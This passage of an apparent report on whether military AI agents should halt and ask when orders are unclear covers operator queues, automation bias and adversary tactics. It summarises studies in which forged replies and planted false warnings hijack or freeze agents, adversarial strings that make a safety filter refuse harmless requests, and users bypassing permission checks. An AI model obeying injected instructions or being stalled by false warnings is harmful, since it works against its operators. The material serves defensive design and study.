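### When stopping is dangerous

Air defence is the clearest case against halting everything. Ukraine intercepted 92% of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones in May 2026, according to Molloy, but the 5–10% that get through in a large attack can still do significant cumulative damage to power stations.

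Suppose that 500 such drones attack a city. At a 92% interception rate, 40 get through. If the defence stops intercepting to ask about an unclear order while 50 of the drones fly past, all 50 get through, along with 8% of the other 450, which is 36. A pause lasting only a tenth of the attack more than doubles the number that get through, from 40 to 86.

A system that fires at everything is also dangerous, because friendly aircraft may be in the same sky. A narrower halt can deal with both dangers. If an order to "engage everything from the north" might include a returning friendly drone, the system can hold fire on that object and keep shooting at those it has identified as Shaheds. The longer the system goes without an answer, the more this approach depends on its ability to tell friendly drones from Shaheds.

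Many aircraft cannot stop. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, and according to Jajcay, even FPV drones, which have four propellers, cannot really hover or linger above a target. For these aircraft, "halt" has to mean a specific action, such as circling, landing or breaking off an attack. Each uses fuel or battery power and may expose the aircraft to enemy fire. If the link cannot be restored, the FAA's procedure ends with deliberately terminating the flight, which is acceptable over empty land but not over a crowded road.

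Designers should therefore specify a safe state for each machine and each phase of its task. The Navy's boats could drift for an hour during a test without much harm, but drifting in a shipping lane would be unsafe. At the bridge, engineers halfway through lifting out a section of deck may be safer finishing the lift than leaving the section hanging from a crane.

### How to need fewer answers

A commander can settle many questions before departure. Crews who launch Ukraine's long-range drones already do this for navigation. One of Molloy's interviewees described mapping every possible route and checking the terrain and altitude at all the critical points. An agent could work through an order in the same way, looking for each point where two readings call for different actions, and then ask about them together. For the bridge order, it might ask:

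- Close the road, or disable the bridge?
- Who confirms that the convoy is clear?
- Do ambulances get through?
- What should I do if I can't reach you?

This would take the commander perhaps a minute, but some questions will come up only when the drones reach the bridge.

The commander can also record what matters most, in order:

1. Protect the convoy.
2. Keep the bridge usable.
3. Let ambulances through.
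4. Keep other traffic moving.

Under this ranking, the agent would choose a barrier over explosives, because a barrier protects the convoy from ordinary traffic and leaves the bridge usable. After the last truck has passed, the agent would keep the road closed while enemy guns could still reach the convoy, because protecting the convoy ranks above moving traffic.

But a strict ranking doesn't account for proportion. An agent that followed it literally might hold an ambulance for an hour to spare the convoy a tiny risk, or destroy the bridge to make the convoy slightly safer. The commander could prevent this by adding limits that no priority overrides, such as "No demolition without my word" and "No ambulance waits more than five minutes."

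The agent should have a short question ready for when the link returns for a few seconds. The agent and the commander could agree on a code beforehand, so that "Q1, doing A, 14:20" means that the agent is asking about the bridge, has closed the road and wrote the message at 14:20. The commander could reply "A" to approve or "B" to order the bridge disabled. The code also needs a reply for "neither", in case the commander meant something else. A short transmission also gives the enemy less time to locate the sender.

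The message includes the time to guard against late answers. If "B" arrives at 15:00, the commander may have based it on the situation at 14:20, before the convoy changed its route. The agent should then send an update and get confirmation before the engineers do anything irreversible.

### Should halting be the default?

When the link is lost, the commander can neither answer the agent's questions nor correct its mistakes. A commander who sees engineers carrying explosives onto the bridge can call them back while the link works, but without it, the agent's wrong guess may go unnoticed until the bridge has been destroyed. The agent therefore has good reason to be more cautious when it is out of contact, particularly about acts it cannot reverse. Nearby troops can also predict a halt more easily than a plan the agent improvises.

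The argument against halting is that an enemy will not wait. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, describes a conflict "fought at machine speed", and Russia already has the V2U. If an agent halts whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it with a jammer. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every use of its autonomous systems. That warning is about how soon the United States should start experimenting with autonomy, but a similar argument applies during a battle, because a halted force leaves the next move to its opponent.

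The evidence from Ukraine supports this argument only in part. CSIS itself says a typical strike by either side involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Even under the best conditions, Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike, which would often leave time for a question. Enemy jamming also grounded the enemy's own radio-controlled drones, so a pause did not always favour the enemy. It would favour an enemy with fibre-optic or autonomous drones, which are becoming more common.

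The need to keep fighting through jamming is also a weaker argument for letting agents guess than it first appears. Much of the autonomy used in Ukraine lets a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. A force can expand this kind of autonomy and still require its agents to hold back when they do not know which target the person chose.

A single default for every action would therefore be a mistake. If nobody can answer, the agent should halt a demolition or an attack on a target that the commander may not have meant, and the force should accept that it will sometimes lose an opportunity. When defending against an attack already under way, the agent should by default continue to engage identified threats. The hardest case at the bridge is enemy armour approaching while the link is down, because the force could lose the convoy either by demolishing the bridge mistakenly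 or by leaving it intact. The commander has to decide what the agent should do in that case before the drones leave.

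## How many questions can a human operator handle?

One operator can keep up with about 20 agents if each asks one question an hour and an answer takes two minutes. With more agents, waits grow quickly. People who approve many requests in a row also tend to stop reading them carefully.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the two times together, and fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

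fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose the agent at the east bridge can work for 58 minutes before it has to ask a question, and the operator takes two minutes to answer. The agent needs two minutes of the operator's time in every 60, so the operator could in theory run 30 such agents. A car has almost no neglect time because the driver must keep steering, so its fan-out is about 1.

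Designers can raise fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, without making the robots more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer while it gets less done. They also warn that a robot can seem to be making good progress while it heads into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that guesses silently never needs the operator, so its fan-out looks excellent until someone discovers that it guessed wrong. A force that chose an orchestrator by the number of vehicles per operator would reward silent guesses unless it also counted mistakes.

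People also leave robots alone for less time than the robots could manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it got there or stopped making progress. This consistently gave longer times than they saw in use. Users noticed dead ends and redirected robots early, and they often set short goals because they did not trust a robot with longer ones. A commander who doesn't trust an agent would probably also check on it between its questions, using attention that is counted as available in the formula.

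### Time spent waiting for the operator

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

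If each agent in the bridge example waited four minutes for attention, fan-out would fall from 30 to about 11.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of them military officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences, in one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. The participants used one of four displays:

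- a text table of the mission schedule
- a colour-coded timeline
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Most of the waiting happened because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention. These waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. They averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue.

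Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36–67%, depending on the display. Even with automatic firing, which left operators with the least to do, it fell by 36%. In the harder session, operators whose display highlighted busy periods became fixated on smoothing out the schedule, lost track of what the drones were doing and could not control even four of them effectively.

These percentages are rough, because only three people used each display. But they suggest an advantage for agents that ask, because asking alerts the operator that the agent needs help. Asking helps only with problems the agent has noticed, and the operator may not read the message. The drones in this experiment already sent status messages to a window on the screen.

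The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent, which won't be true of many military fleets. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator in which one operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once. An operator who switches from a boat's question to an aircraft's has to recall different capabilities as well as a different situation.

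### A queue of questions

Fan-out gives an upper limit on the number of agents, and queueing theory can estimate how long each one waits. Suppose that each agent asks once an hour on average, at random times, and that an answer takes two minutes on average. With n agents, where n is below 30, the average time in minutes from asking a question to having a complete answer is:

60 ÷ (30 − n)

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait, including the answer | Chance of an answer within ten minutes |
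|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 81% |
| 21 | 70% | 6.7 minutes | 78% |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 57% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 28% |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

Going from 20 agents to 28 makes the wait for an answer five times as long. At 30, questions arrive as fast as the operator can answer them, so the operator has no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell.

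These waits affect whether an agent should ask. In the earlier calculation for the bridge, asking was better than halting at once only if the chance of a reply within ten minutes was above 60%. An operator with 24 agents would meet that standard (63%), but one with 25 would not. The agent at the bridge therefore needs data on the length of its operator's queue, because the same doubt about an order could justify asking when the queue is short but halting at once when it is long.

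Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the calculation here, an operator reaches that level with 21 agents. That figure is for an operator with no other duties, so the practical limit is probably lower for someone who also has to run a convoy.

It also assumes that the operator answers questions in the order they arrive, and that many answers are short and a few are long. If every answer took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be four minutes with 20 agents and 16 minutes with 28. It further assumes that agents keep asking at the same rate while they wait. If they stopped all work instead, the queue would level off, but only because many of them would be idle.

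The least realistic assumption for a battle is that questions arrive independently. Enemy jamming may cut off all the agents at once, and they may all have questions when it stops. If 20 agents asked at the same moment, they would wait an average of 21 minutes for an answer, and the last would wait 40.

### What an interruption costs

Answering a question involves more than saying "close the road". Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

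1. checking all the robots and choosing which one to help
2. recalling that robot's goals and problems
3. working out what it should do
4. giving the command

When someone runs several robots, giving the command is reportedly a minor part of the work. One part of the work grows with the number of robots, and another grows as their situations become more varied. An operator with 20 agents will therefore probably need longer for each answer than an operator with five.

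In a busy queue, even a small increase in answer time can make waits much longer. If the operator needed an extra 30 seconds to recall the situation for each two-minute answer, the average wait with 20 agents would rise from six minutes to 15, and the queue would grow without limit at 24 agents instead of 30.

The actual figure is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone a person was working on, but not when that person had finished remembering what the drone was doing. They also describe a conflict between concentrating on one task and staying alert for messages about others. A commander who answers every question promptly may therefore plan the convoy's route less well, and none of these waiting times include that loss.

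### Why people approve what a machine proposes

Even with few questions waiting, an operator may answer carelessly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that this bias can undermine human control of military AI, particularly when people work fast and under pressure.

Two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this can happen. On 23 March, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery received no identification signal from the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay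 through another battery. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On 2 April, the software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot shot it down, killing the pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that Patriot operators had learned in training to trust the software.

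The crew that shot down the Tornado faced one urgent decision rather than a long list of questions, and the machine's label showed no uncertainty. An alert such as "Probably a missile, but no identification signal, and it could be an aircraft" would have given them a reason to hesitate. They might still have fired, because they had only a minute to decide and could reach headquarters only through another battery.

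Software developers answer far more requests, most of them trivial. Claude Code, the coding agent described earlier, long asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

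To find out how closely people were reading requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. A separate model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

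The experiment supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. A soldier approving a strike has much stronger reasons to pay attention, so the 5% rejection rate does not predict the rate for military operators. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them, because repetition dulls attention in most kinds of work.

Operator fatigue may undermine clarifying questions less than requests for permission. A tired operator can approve "Run this command?" without reading it, but has to make a choice to answer "Close the road or disable the bridge?" The message "Closing the road only, bridge left intact" is closer to a permission request, because the agent carries on unless somebody objects. This saves the operator time, but it works as a safeguard only while the operator still reads such messages.

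Annoyed users may also turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A commander who told an agent to stop asking about ambulances might unintentionally stop it from asking about explosives too.

### Can people check targets at the present pace?

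On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon who could describe how the checks work in practice.

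Four months earlier, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that AI tools had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley said the tools had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

The number of targets is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the 13,000 strikes took place over six weeks, there were about 13 an hour. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, just over two people working without a break could cover them all, and four could do it with time to spare. Even at five hours per target, the work would take about 65 people on duty at a time. Stanley puts the number of users of Maven Smart System, the main targeting platform, at more than 50,000.

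The time available for each target is a much harder limit. If a checker has only seconds, adding more checkers will not help, because nobody can compare a target with independent evidence that quickly. It is unclear whether checkers do have only seconds. Stanley does not specify which step takes seconds, and he also says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region has fallen from weeks to hours. Some of those hours could go to human checks.

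The critics' warning is therefore plausible, but neither side's public figures are enough to confirm or refute it. The most useful numbers would be how long a person spends on each target and how often they reject the software's suggestion. If people almost never reject a suggestion, the software may be very good or they may have stopped checking, and only a separate review of the strikes could show which.

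*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, accepts that speed has military value but raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities. Orders are likely to be harder to interpret in those settings, so agents would have more questions for operators, who would have no more time to answer them.

### Ways to lighten the load

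A force can change how questions reach the operator. Here is what four changes would do to the queue with 28 agents, keeping the other assumptions the same:

| Change | Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 minutes |
| Batching | Agents send two questions together, and the operator needs three minutes for both | 10 minutes |
| Ranking by stakes | A tenth of the questions go to the front of the queue | 4 minutes for those, 33 for the rest |
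| Routing to a second operator | Either operator can answer any question | 2.6 minutes |
| Stated readings | The average answer takes one minute | 1.9 minutes |

These are calculations, not measurements, and each change has drawbacks that the figures omit.

Batching saves time because the operator has to recall the agent's situation only once. But the ten minutes do not include the time an agent spends collecting its questions. An agent that asks once an hour would wait an hour, on average, for a second question to send with the first. Batching is therefore much better suited to questions an agent can find before departure, such as what counts as "clear" and whether ambulances may pass.

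Batching questions may also lead to more careful answers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan presents several decisions together, so the gap is some evidence in favour of batching. The evidence is indirect, because plans may contain more that is worth rejecting.

Ranking questions by stakes gets the most important ones answered first, but it makes the others wait longer and doesn't reduce the operator's work. Many of the less important questions would expire before the operator reached them, and agents should withdraw those so that nobody spends two minutes on each. Officers should fix the ranking categories in advance, with anything involving explosives at the top, because agents have proved poor at adjusting their behaviour to the stakes. The tool should also do the sorting itself, because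 the display that backfired in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment gave operators the extra job of managing their own workload.

Sharing a queue shortens waits even when the number of agents per operator stays the same. If two operators with 28 agents each worked from separate queues, the average wait would be 30 minutes. With a shared queue for all 56 agents, it would be about 16 minutes, because one operator could help while the other was busy with a long answer. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo used an experiment with people and a computer simulation to study several operators sharing a set of robots. The simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when working below maximum capacity, which fits the 70% figure.

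The experiment also found a link between specialisation and performance. A force might therefore send questions about demolition to an engineer officer and questions about the road to someone else, though this loses some of the benefit of sharing. Any second operator also needs to know the commander's purpose and have the authority to decide. Otherwise the agent gets a quick answer from someone who, like Captain Nolan, lacks that knowledge or authority.

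Questions that list two or three possible readings of the order should be quicker to answer because the agent has already identified the options. A commander can answer "Stop: (A) close the road, (B) disable the bridge, (C) neither" with one letter, whereas "Please clarify the order" sends them back to the original wording. The table's estimate that this saves a full minute is a guess. If the commander spends most of the two minutes recalling the situation, listing the options will save little time unless the question also includes a reminder, such as "Convoy twenty minutes away, engineers ready."

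A list of readings can also mislead the operator, who may pick the closest option without thinking of others if the agent has missed the right one. This is a serious risk with current methods, which often left out real alternatives in the kitchen tests by Ivanova and colleagues. The operator can reject the listed readings by choosing "neither", but a tired operator may not do so. When the action is irreversible, agents could also avoid marking one reading as recommended, since a recommendation turns the question back into a request for approval.

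Another approach is to let software answer the routine requests. Anthropic did this in Claude Code, where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work people were doing.

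Military agents could use a similar check for reversible actions within limits the commander has approved, leaving people with fewer and more important questions. If it removed half the questions, the average wait with 28 agents would fall from 30 minutes to under four. But this kind of check detects dangerous actions, not misread orders. It would probably stop an agent from blowing up the bridge without permission, but not from putting up a barrier when the commander needed the bridge out of use.

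## How could an adversary exploit an agent that asks and halts?

An enemy who knows that an agent stops when it is unsure can make it unsure, then block the commander's answer, hide the question among many others or forge a reply. Sending the question can also reveal the agent's location. A force can defend against most of these tactics, but the defences take time and staff, and some make the agent harder for its own side to predict.

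The Department of Defense requires weapons to work as expected against adaptive adversaries, and it lists this requirement immediately before the duty to stop or obtain an operator's input. A weapon that any false report could stop would struggle to meet both.

### Creating doubt

At the east bridge, a false report that friendly troops are still on the far bank would give the agent a good reason to hold off on the demolition, even if the commander had clearly ordered it.

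People have the same weakness. In December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, a few dozen German commandos in American uniforms got behind US lines. They did little direct damage, but American sentries began stopping and quizzing other Americans. One asked General Omar Bradley to name the capital of Illinois. The checks were reasonable, but they slowed traffic when the army badly needed to move.

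Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured a similar effect in software agents. The experiment planted a false warning in material that an agent would read during a task. The warning told it to take no action until an outside review was complete, although the official records showed no problem. Xiao counted how often an agent passed the normal task but failed the version with the warning:

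| Model | Usual instructions | With an added instruction to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The added caution made Gemini the easiest of the three models to stop, but it passed 96% of the normal tasks under both sets of instructions. A force that tested it without a simulated enemy would therefore not see the harm.

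The test resembles military use fairly closely, because military agents will also read reports from some senders they cannot trust. It was too easy in one respect, since the basic warning included a statement that it came from an unverified outside source, which an enemy would leave out. The sample was also small, with each agent attempting 51 tasks once under each condition.

Emphatic wording may influence an agent's decision to halt more than it should. Xiao also described a legal hold on a document in two ways, once with emphatic prohibitions and once as plain facts, and the agent was supposed to stop in both cases. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek always stopped when it read the prohibitions and never when it read the plain facts. The gap was smaller and statistically uncertain for the other models, and DeepSeek showed no gap in a set of publishing tasks. If military agents share this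 tendency, an adversary could stop them with an emphatic false warning, even though they would ignore a true warning that was plainly worded.

Attackers can also make separate safety filters block legitimate work. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found strings of about 30 characters that made one filter, Llama Guard 3, reject over 97% of harmless requests. This is a more distant analogy, because the attacker had to know the filter's internal parameters and be able to alter the user's requests. Still, an enemy who captured a drone carrying its filter might learn those parameters.

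### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that this worked in smaller outages. During this one, the requests formed a backlog, and some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion.

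Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and that the fleet had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself, and some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's helpline, mostly on hold. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some of the taxis blocked one another, a problem that a designer would miss by treating each halt as independent.

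The nearest real case of a fleet that asks and halts under strain is that of robotaxis during a power outage, though nobody attacked them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so the same event that led the taxis to ask questions made answers harder to get. An enemy could create the same combination by jamming the link just as the agents need it. Ordinary link failures are less harmful because they aren't timed to those moments.

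This timing makes any asking threshold based on peacetime experience unreliable. In the earlier bridge calculation, asking had an expected loss of 27 − 20q, where q is the chance of a reply, and halting at once had a loss of 15. If operators answered 90% of questions during exercises, that rate gives asking an expected loss of 9, which is clearly better than halting. If the enemy jams the link so that only 20% of questions get a reply, the expected loss from asking rises to 23. An agent that still relies on the exercise figure will keep asking when it should halt at once.

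The enemy can also choose how often the agent has reason to doubt its orders. Suppose that exercises produced 100 reports of friendly troops on the bridge and that 90 were true. If ignoring a true report causes 100 units of harm, ignoring one of these reports causes 90 units on average. If the enemy then adds 900 false reports, only 9% are true, and the average harm from ignoring one falls to 9 units. An agent that causes between 9 and 90 units of harm by halting should therefore halt in the first case but not in the second.

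An agent that adapted by ignoring the reports would endanger the troops mentioned in the 90 true ones. The enemy could then stop sending false reports and still benefit, because the agent would ignore the true ones. Adjusting the threshold can't solve this for long, so the agent needs some way to tell true reports from false ones.

### Flooding the operator

A few false alarms can overwhelm an operator who is already busy. In the queue described earlier, adding eight questions an hour to the existing 20 raised the average wait from six minutes to 30.

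The best-documented attack of this kind targets login systems. Many organisations send a prompt to a user's phone and let the user in once they tap "approve". CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how an attacker with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they think it is genuine.

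A military operator would probably suffer much the same fatigue. But while a login attacker sends the prompts and needs only one "yes", an enemy at the bridge would have to make the agents ask the questions, for example by giving many of them conflicting reports. The enemy could gain from slow answers as well as careless ones.

Flooding the operator with questions can also have a lasting effect if the operator turns them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 reports of problems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, which the study attributes to prompts that were too frequent and told users too little. An enemy could then stop the flood, and the agent would still act without asking.

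### Forging the answer

An agent that has asked a question expects the reply to tell it what to do, which makes a forged reply unusually effective. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 728 combinations of an attacker's goal and an office, messaging, travel or banking task. In one version, the agent had complete instructions and found the attacker's instruction in ordinary data. In the other, the task lacked one detail, the agent asked for it, and the reply contained both the detail and the attacker's instruction.

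OpenAI's o3 carried out the attacker's goal in 1.8% of cases in the first version and 34.0% in the second. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 11.1% to 63.1%. Agents often completed the user's task too, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both versions, so the weakness is not inevitable.

On a military network, encryption should make replies harder to tamper with than they were in this test. However, the attacker's instructions in the test were unrelated to the question, so the model had a chance to detect them. A forged reply to the bridge question could simply be "disable it", and no model could identify that as an enemy's reply from the words alone.

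Armed forces have lost people to forged radio messages even when they had a way to detect the forgery. In 1942, German counter-intelligence in the occupied Netherlands began sending messages to London through captured British agents' radios. One captured operator left out his security check as a warning, but staff in London did not act on the omission and kept sending agents, and the Germans captured dozens more.

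### Giving away a position

German submarines in the Second World War had to report to headquarters by radio, and Allied ships and shore stations took bearings on the signals to find the submarines. The German navy shortened its messages, but Allied equipment could locate the source of even very brief ones.

The analogy is close for an agent that would otherwise keep radio silence, as Ukrainian units often have reason to do, but weaker for a drone that already transmits video, since one more message adds little risk. The reply may reveal more than the question, because the enemy can use it to locate the commander. Even if the enemy cannot read the messages, a burst of questions from the drones near one bridge suggests that something is about to happen there.

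### Why a predictable halt is worth more to the enemy

Driverless vehicles face a civilian version of this problem. If a vehicle always gives way, pedestrians learn that they can step in front of it, and it may hardly move. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a control method based on game theory that makes the vehicle more likely to slow down as a pedestrian approaches, but never certain to. The small chance that it will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to yield.

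In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the path of a very slow vehicle 20 times. The model fitted their behaviour well, but the experiment had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it does not measure how much uncertainty about yielding helped. The most relevant result came from three emergency stops. The people involved said that they had been deliberately testing the safety operator, who would stop the vehicle, and that they would have been less aggressive without an operator on board.

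A similar calculation applies at the bridge. Suppose staging a convincing false report takes the enemy 10 units of effort, and each halt does the force 15 units of harm. If the agent always halts, the enemy's net gain is 5. If it halts only two times in three, the enemy gains nothing on average. The enemy can also plan around a predictable halt more easily, by having its vehicles ready to cross during the ten minutes when it knows the agent will wait.

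The agent can create this uncertainty by varying things such as how long it waits for a reply, where its drones circle and whom it asks next. Having it sometimes ignore a warning before a demolition would be reckless.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it helps against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated replies | Forged answers | Keys to issue and replace, and no way in for a commander who has lost them |
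| A second sensor or source before halting | False warnings | Time, extra equipment and the risk of dismissing a true warning |
| Limits on question rates | Flooding | An agent may have no questions left when it needs one |
| Alarms when questions surge | Flooding and coordinated false warnings | Staff to respond, and false alarms during a real crisis |
| Varied fallbacks | Plans built around the halt | More behaviour to test, and more confusion for friendly troops |

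These measures help much less with jamming or radio emissions, where the agent depends mainly on questions asked before departure and on fallbacks its commander has approved.

Authentication means that the agent accepts a reply only if it carries a code that an authorised device produced for that particular question. If the code verified only the sender, an enemy could record a genuine "yes" to a question about a barrier and replay it in answer to a question about a demolition. Authentication does not protect the agent if the enemy has captured the device, or if a genuine operator has believed a false report.

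Login systems offer a way to make approval more deliberate. CISA recommends "number matching", in which users must type a number from the login screen into their phone, so they cannot approve a request without seeing that screen. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Carpenter quotes in a public comment, rejects one-tap approval because it lets people approve without checking. A military system could similarly require an operator to type the name of the bridge before approving its demolition. The few seconds this adds would be acceptable for a rare and irreversible act, but too long for every question about traffic.

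Filters that look for suspicious text are a weaker substitute. Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on Gemini 3 Flash. One removed suspicious passages and cut the success of forged replies from 35.7% to 27.0%, while the other restricted the agent's tools and cut it to 23.9%. A short menu of permitted replies would help more at the bridge, because an enemy could choose a wrong option but not add a new order. However, the commander could not add an explanation, and would need another way to say anything the menu did not cover.

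Xiao tested second-source checking by labeling how trustworthy each source was and telling the agent to compare any unverified warning with official records or the content itself before stopping. DeepSeek and Gemini each completed all 15 document tasks that contained false warnings, up from 27% and 13% when they were told to put caution first. GPT-5.4 improved from 33% to 73% on these tasks, but only from 31% to 38% on publishing tasks.

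The experiment supplied the labels, and Xiao did not test how a real system would establish them. Forging the label on a false warning had little effect in the document tasks, because agents could still check the official record. When Xiao altered that record too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was the correct response to the altered record. An enemy who can change a force's official records can therefore still cause a halt.

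At the bridge, the agent could send a drone to look at the far bank. A second drone with the same camera and software would not be an independent source, since the same dummy vehicle may fool both. Failing to spot troops is also weak evidence that none are there, since they may be hiding. The agent should delay the demolition while it checks and continue any tasks the warning does not affect.

Limiting how often an agent can ask questions protects the operator, but an enemy could use up the agent's allowance by creating trivial doubts before an important one arises. A force should therefore exempt questions about irreversible acts from the limit and combine repeated questions about the same thing. Even then, operators who get fewer questions may not answer them more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people who wrote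 standing rules for when an agent had to ask. These people saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond what the agent should do, but approved a larger share of the ones they saw. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

Letting operators choose "always allow" would further reduce the number of questions the agent asks. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the agent may do.

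Waymo added an alarm for sudden increases in questions after the San Francisco blackout. During the blackout, requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service 55 minutes later. An alarm might have shortened that delay, but a force in battle can rarely suspend operations, so it would need reserve operators or a plan for which questions to drop. CISA also advises investigating the prompts that users deny, since a refusal may be the first sign of an attack. Operators could likewise investigate questions that turn out to have no real cause.

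Waymo can now also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask fewer questions about dark signals there, which makes sense during a power cut. In war, an enemy who learned of such a setting might try to trigger it to make the agents less cautious, so a person should confirm the cause before relaxing any rule about force.

Varying the fallback gives up some of the predictability that lost-link procedures are meant to provide. A commander could choose one of several tested fallbacks before each mission and tell only the troops who need to know. This keeps the agent mostly predictable to friendly troops, but it requires more briefing, and a unit might be told the wrong fallback.

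### Would it be safer to remove the halt?

One objection to letting an agent halt and ask questions is that an adversary could freeze it with a false warning or send it a forged reply. The results from Sehwag and colleagues give this objection some force, since most of the models in their study were much easier to hijack after asking a question.

But an enemy can deceive an agent that guesses by making the wrong reading look right. A few dummy tanks on the far bank could lead the agent to read "stop traffic" as an order to disable the bridge, and it would then destroy its own side's crossing without reporting its uncertainty. Decoys fool human pilots too, and NATO's bombed dummy tanks over Kosovo in 1999. Kimi K2.5 followed the attacker's instruction in 11.1% of cases even when its task was clear and it had no need to ask. Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate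 hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, a danger that comes from weapons acting rather than halting.

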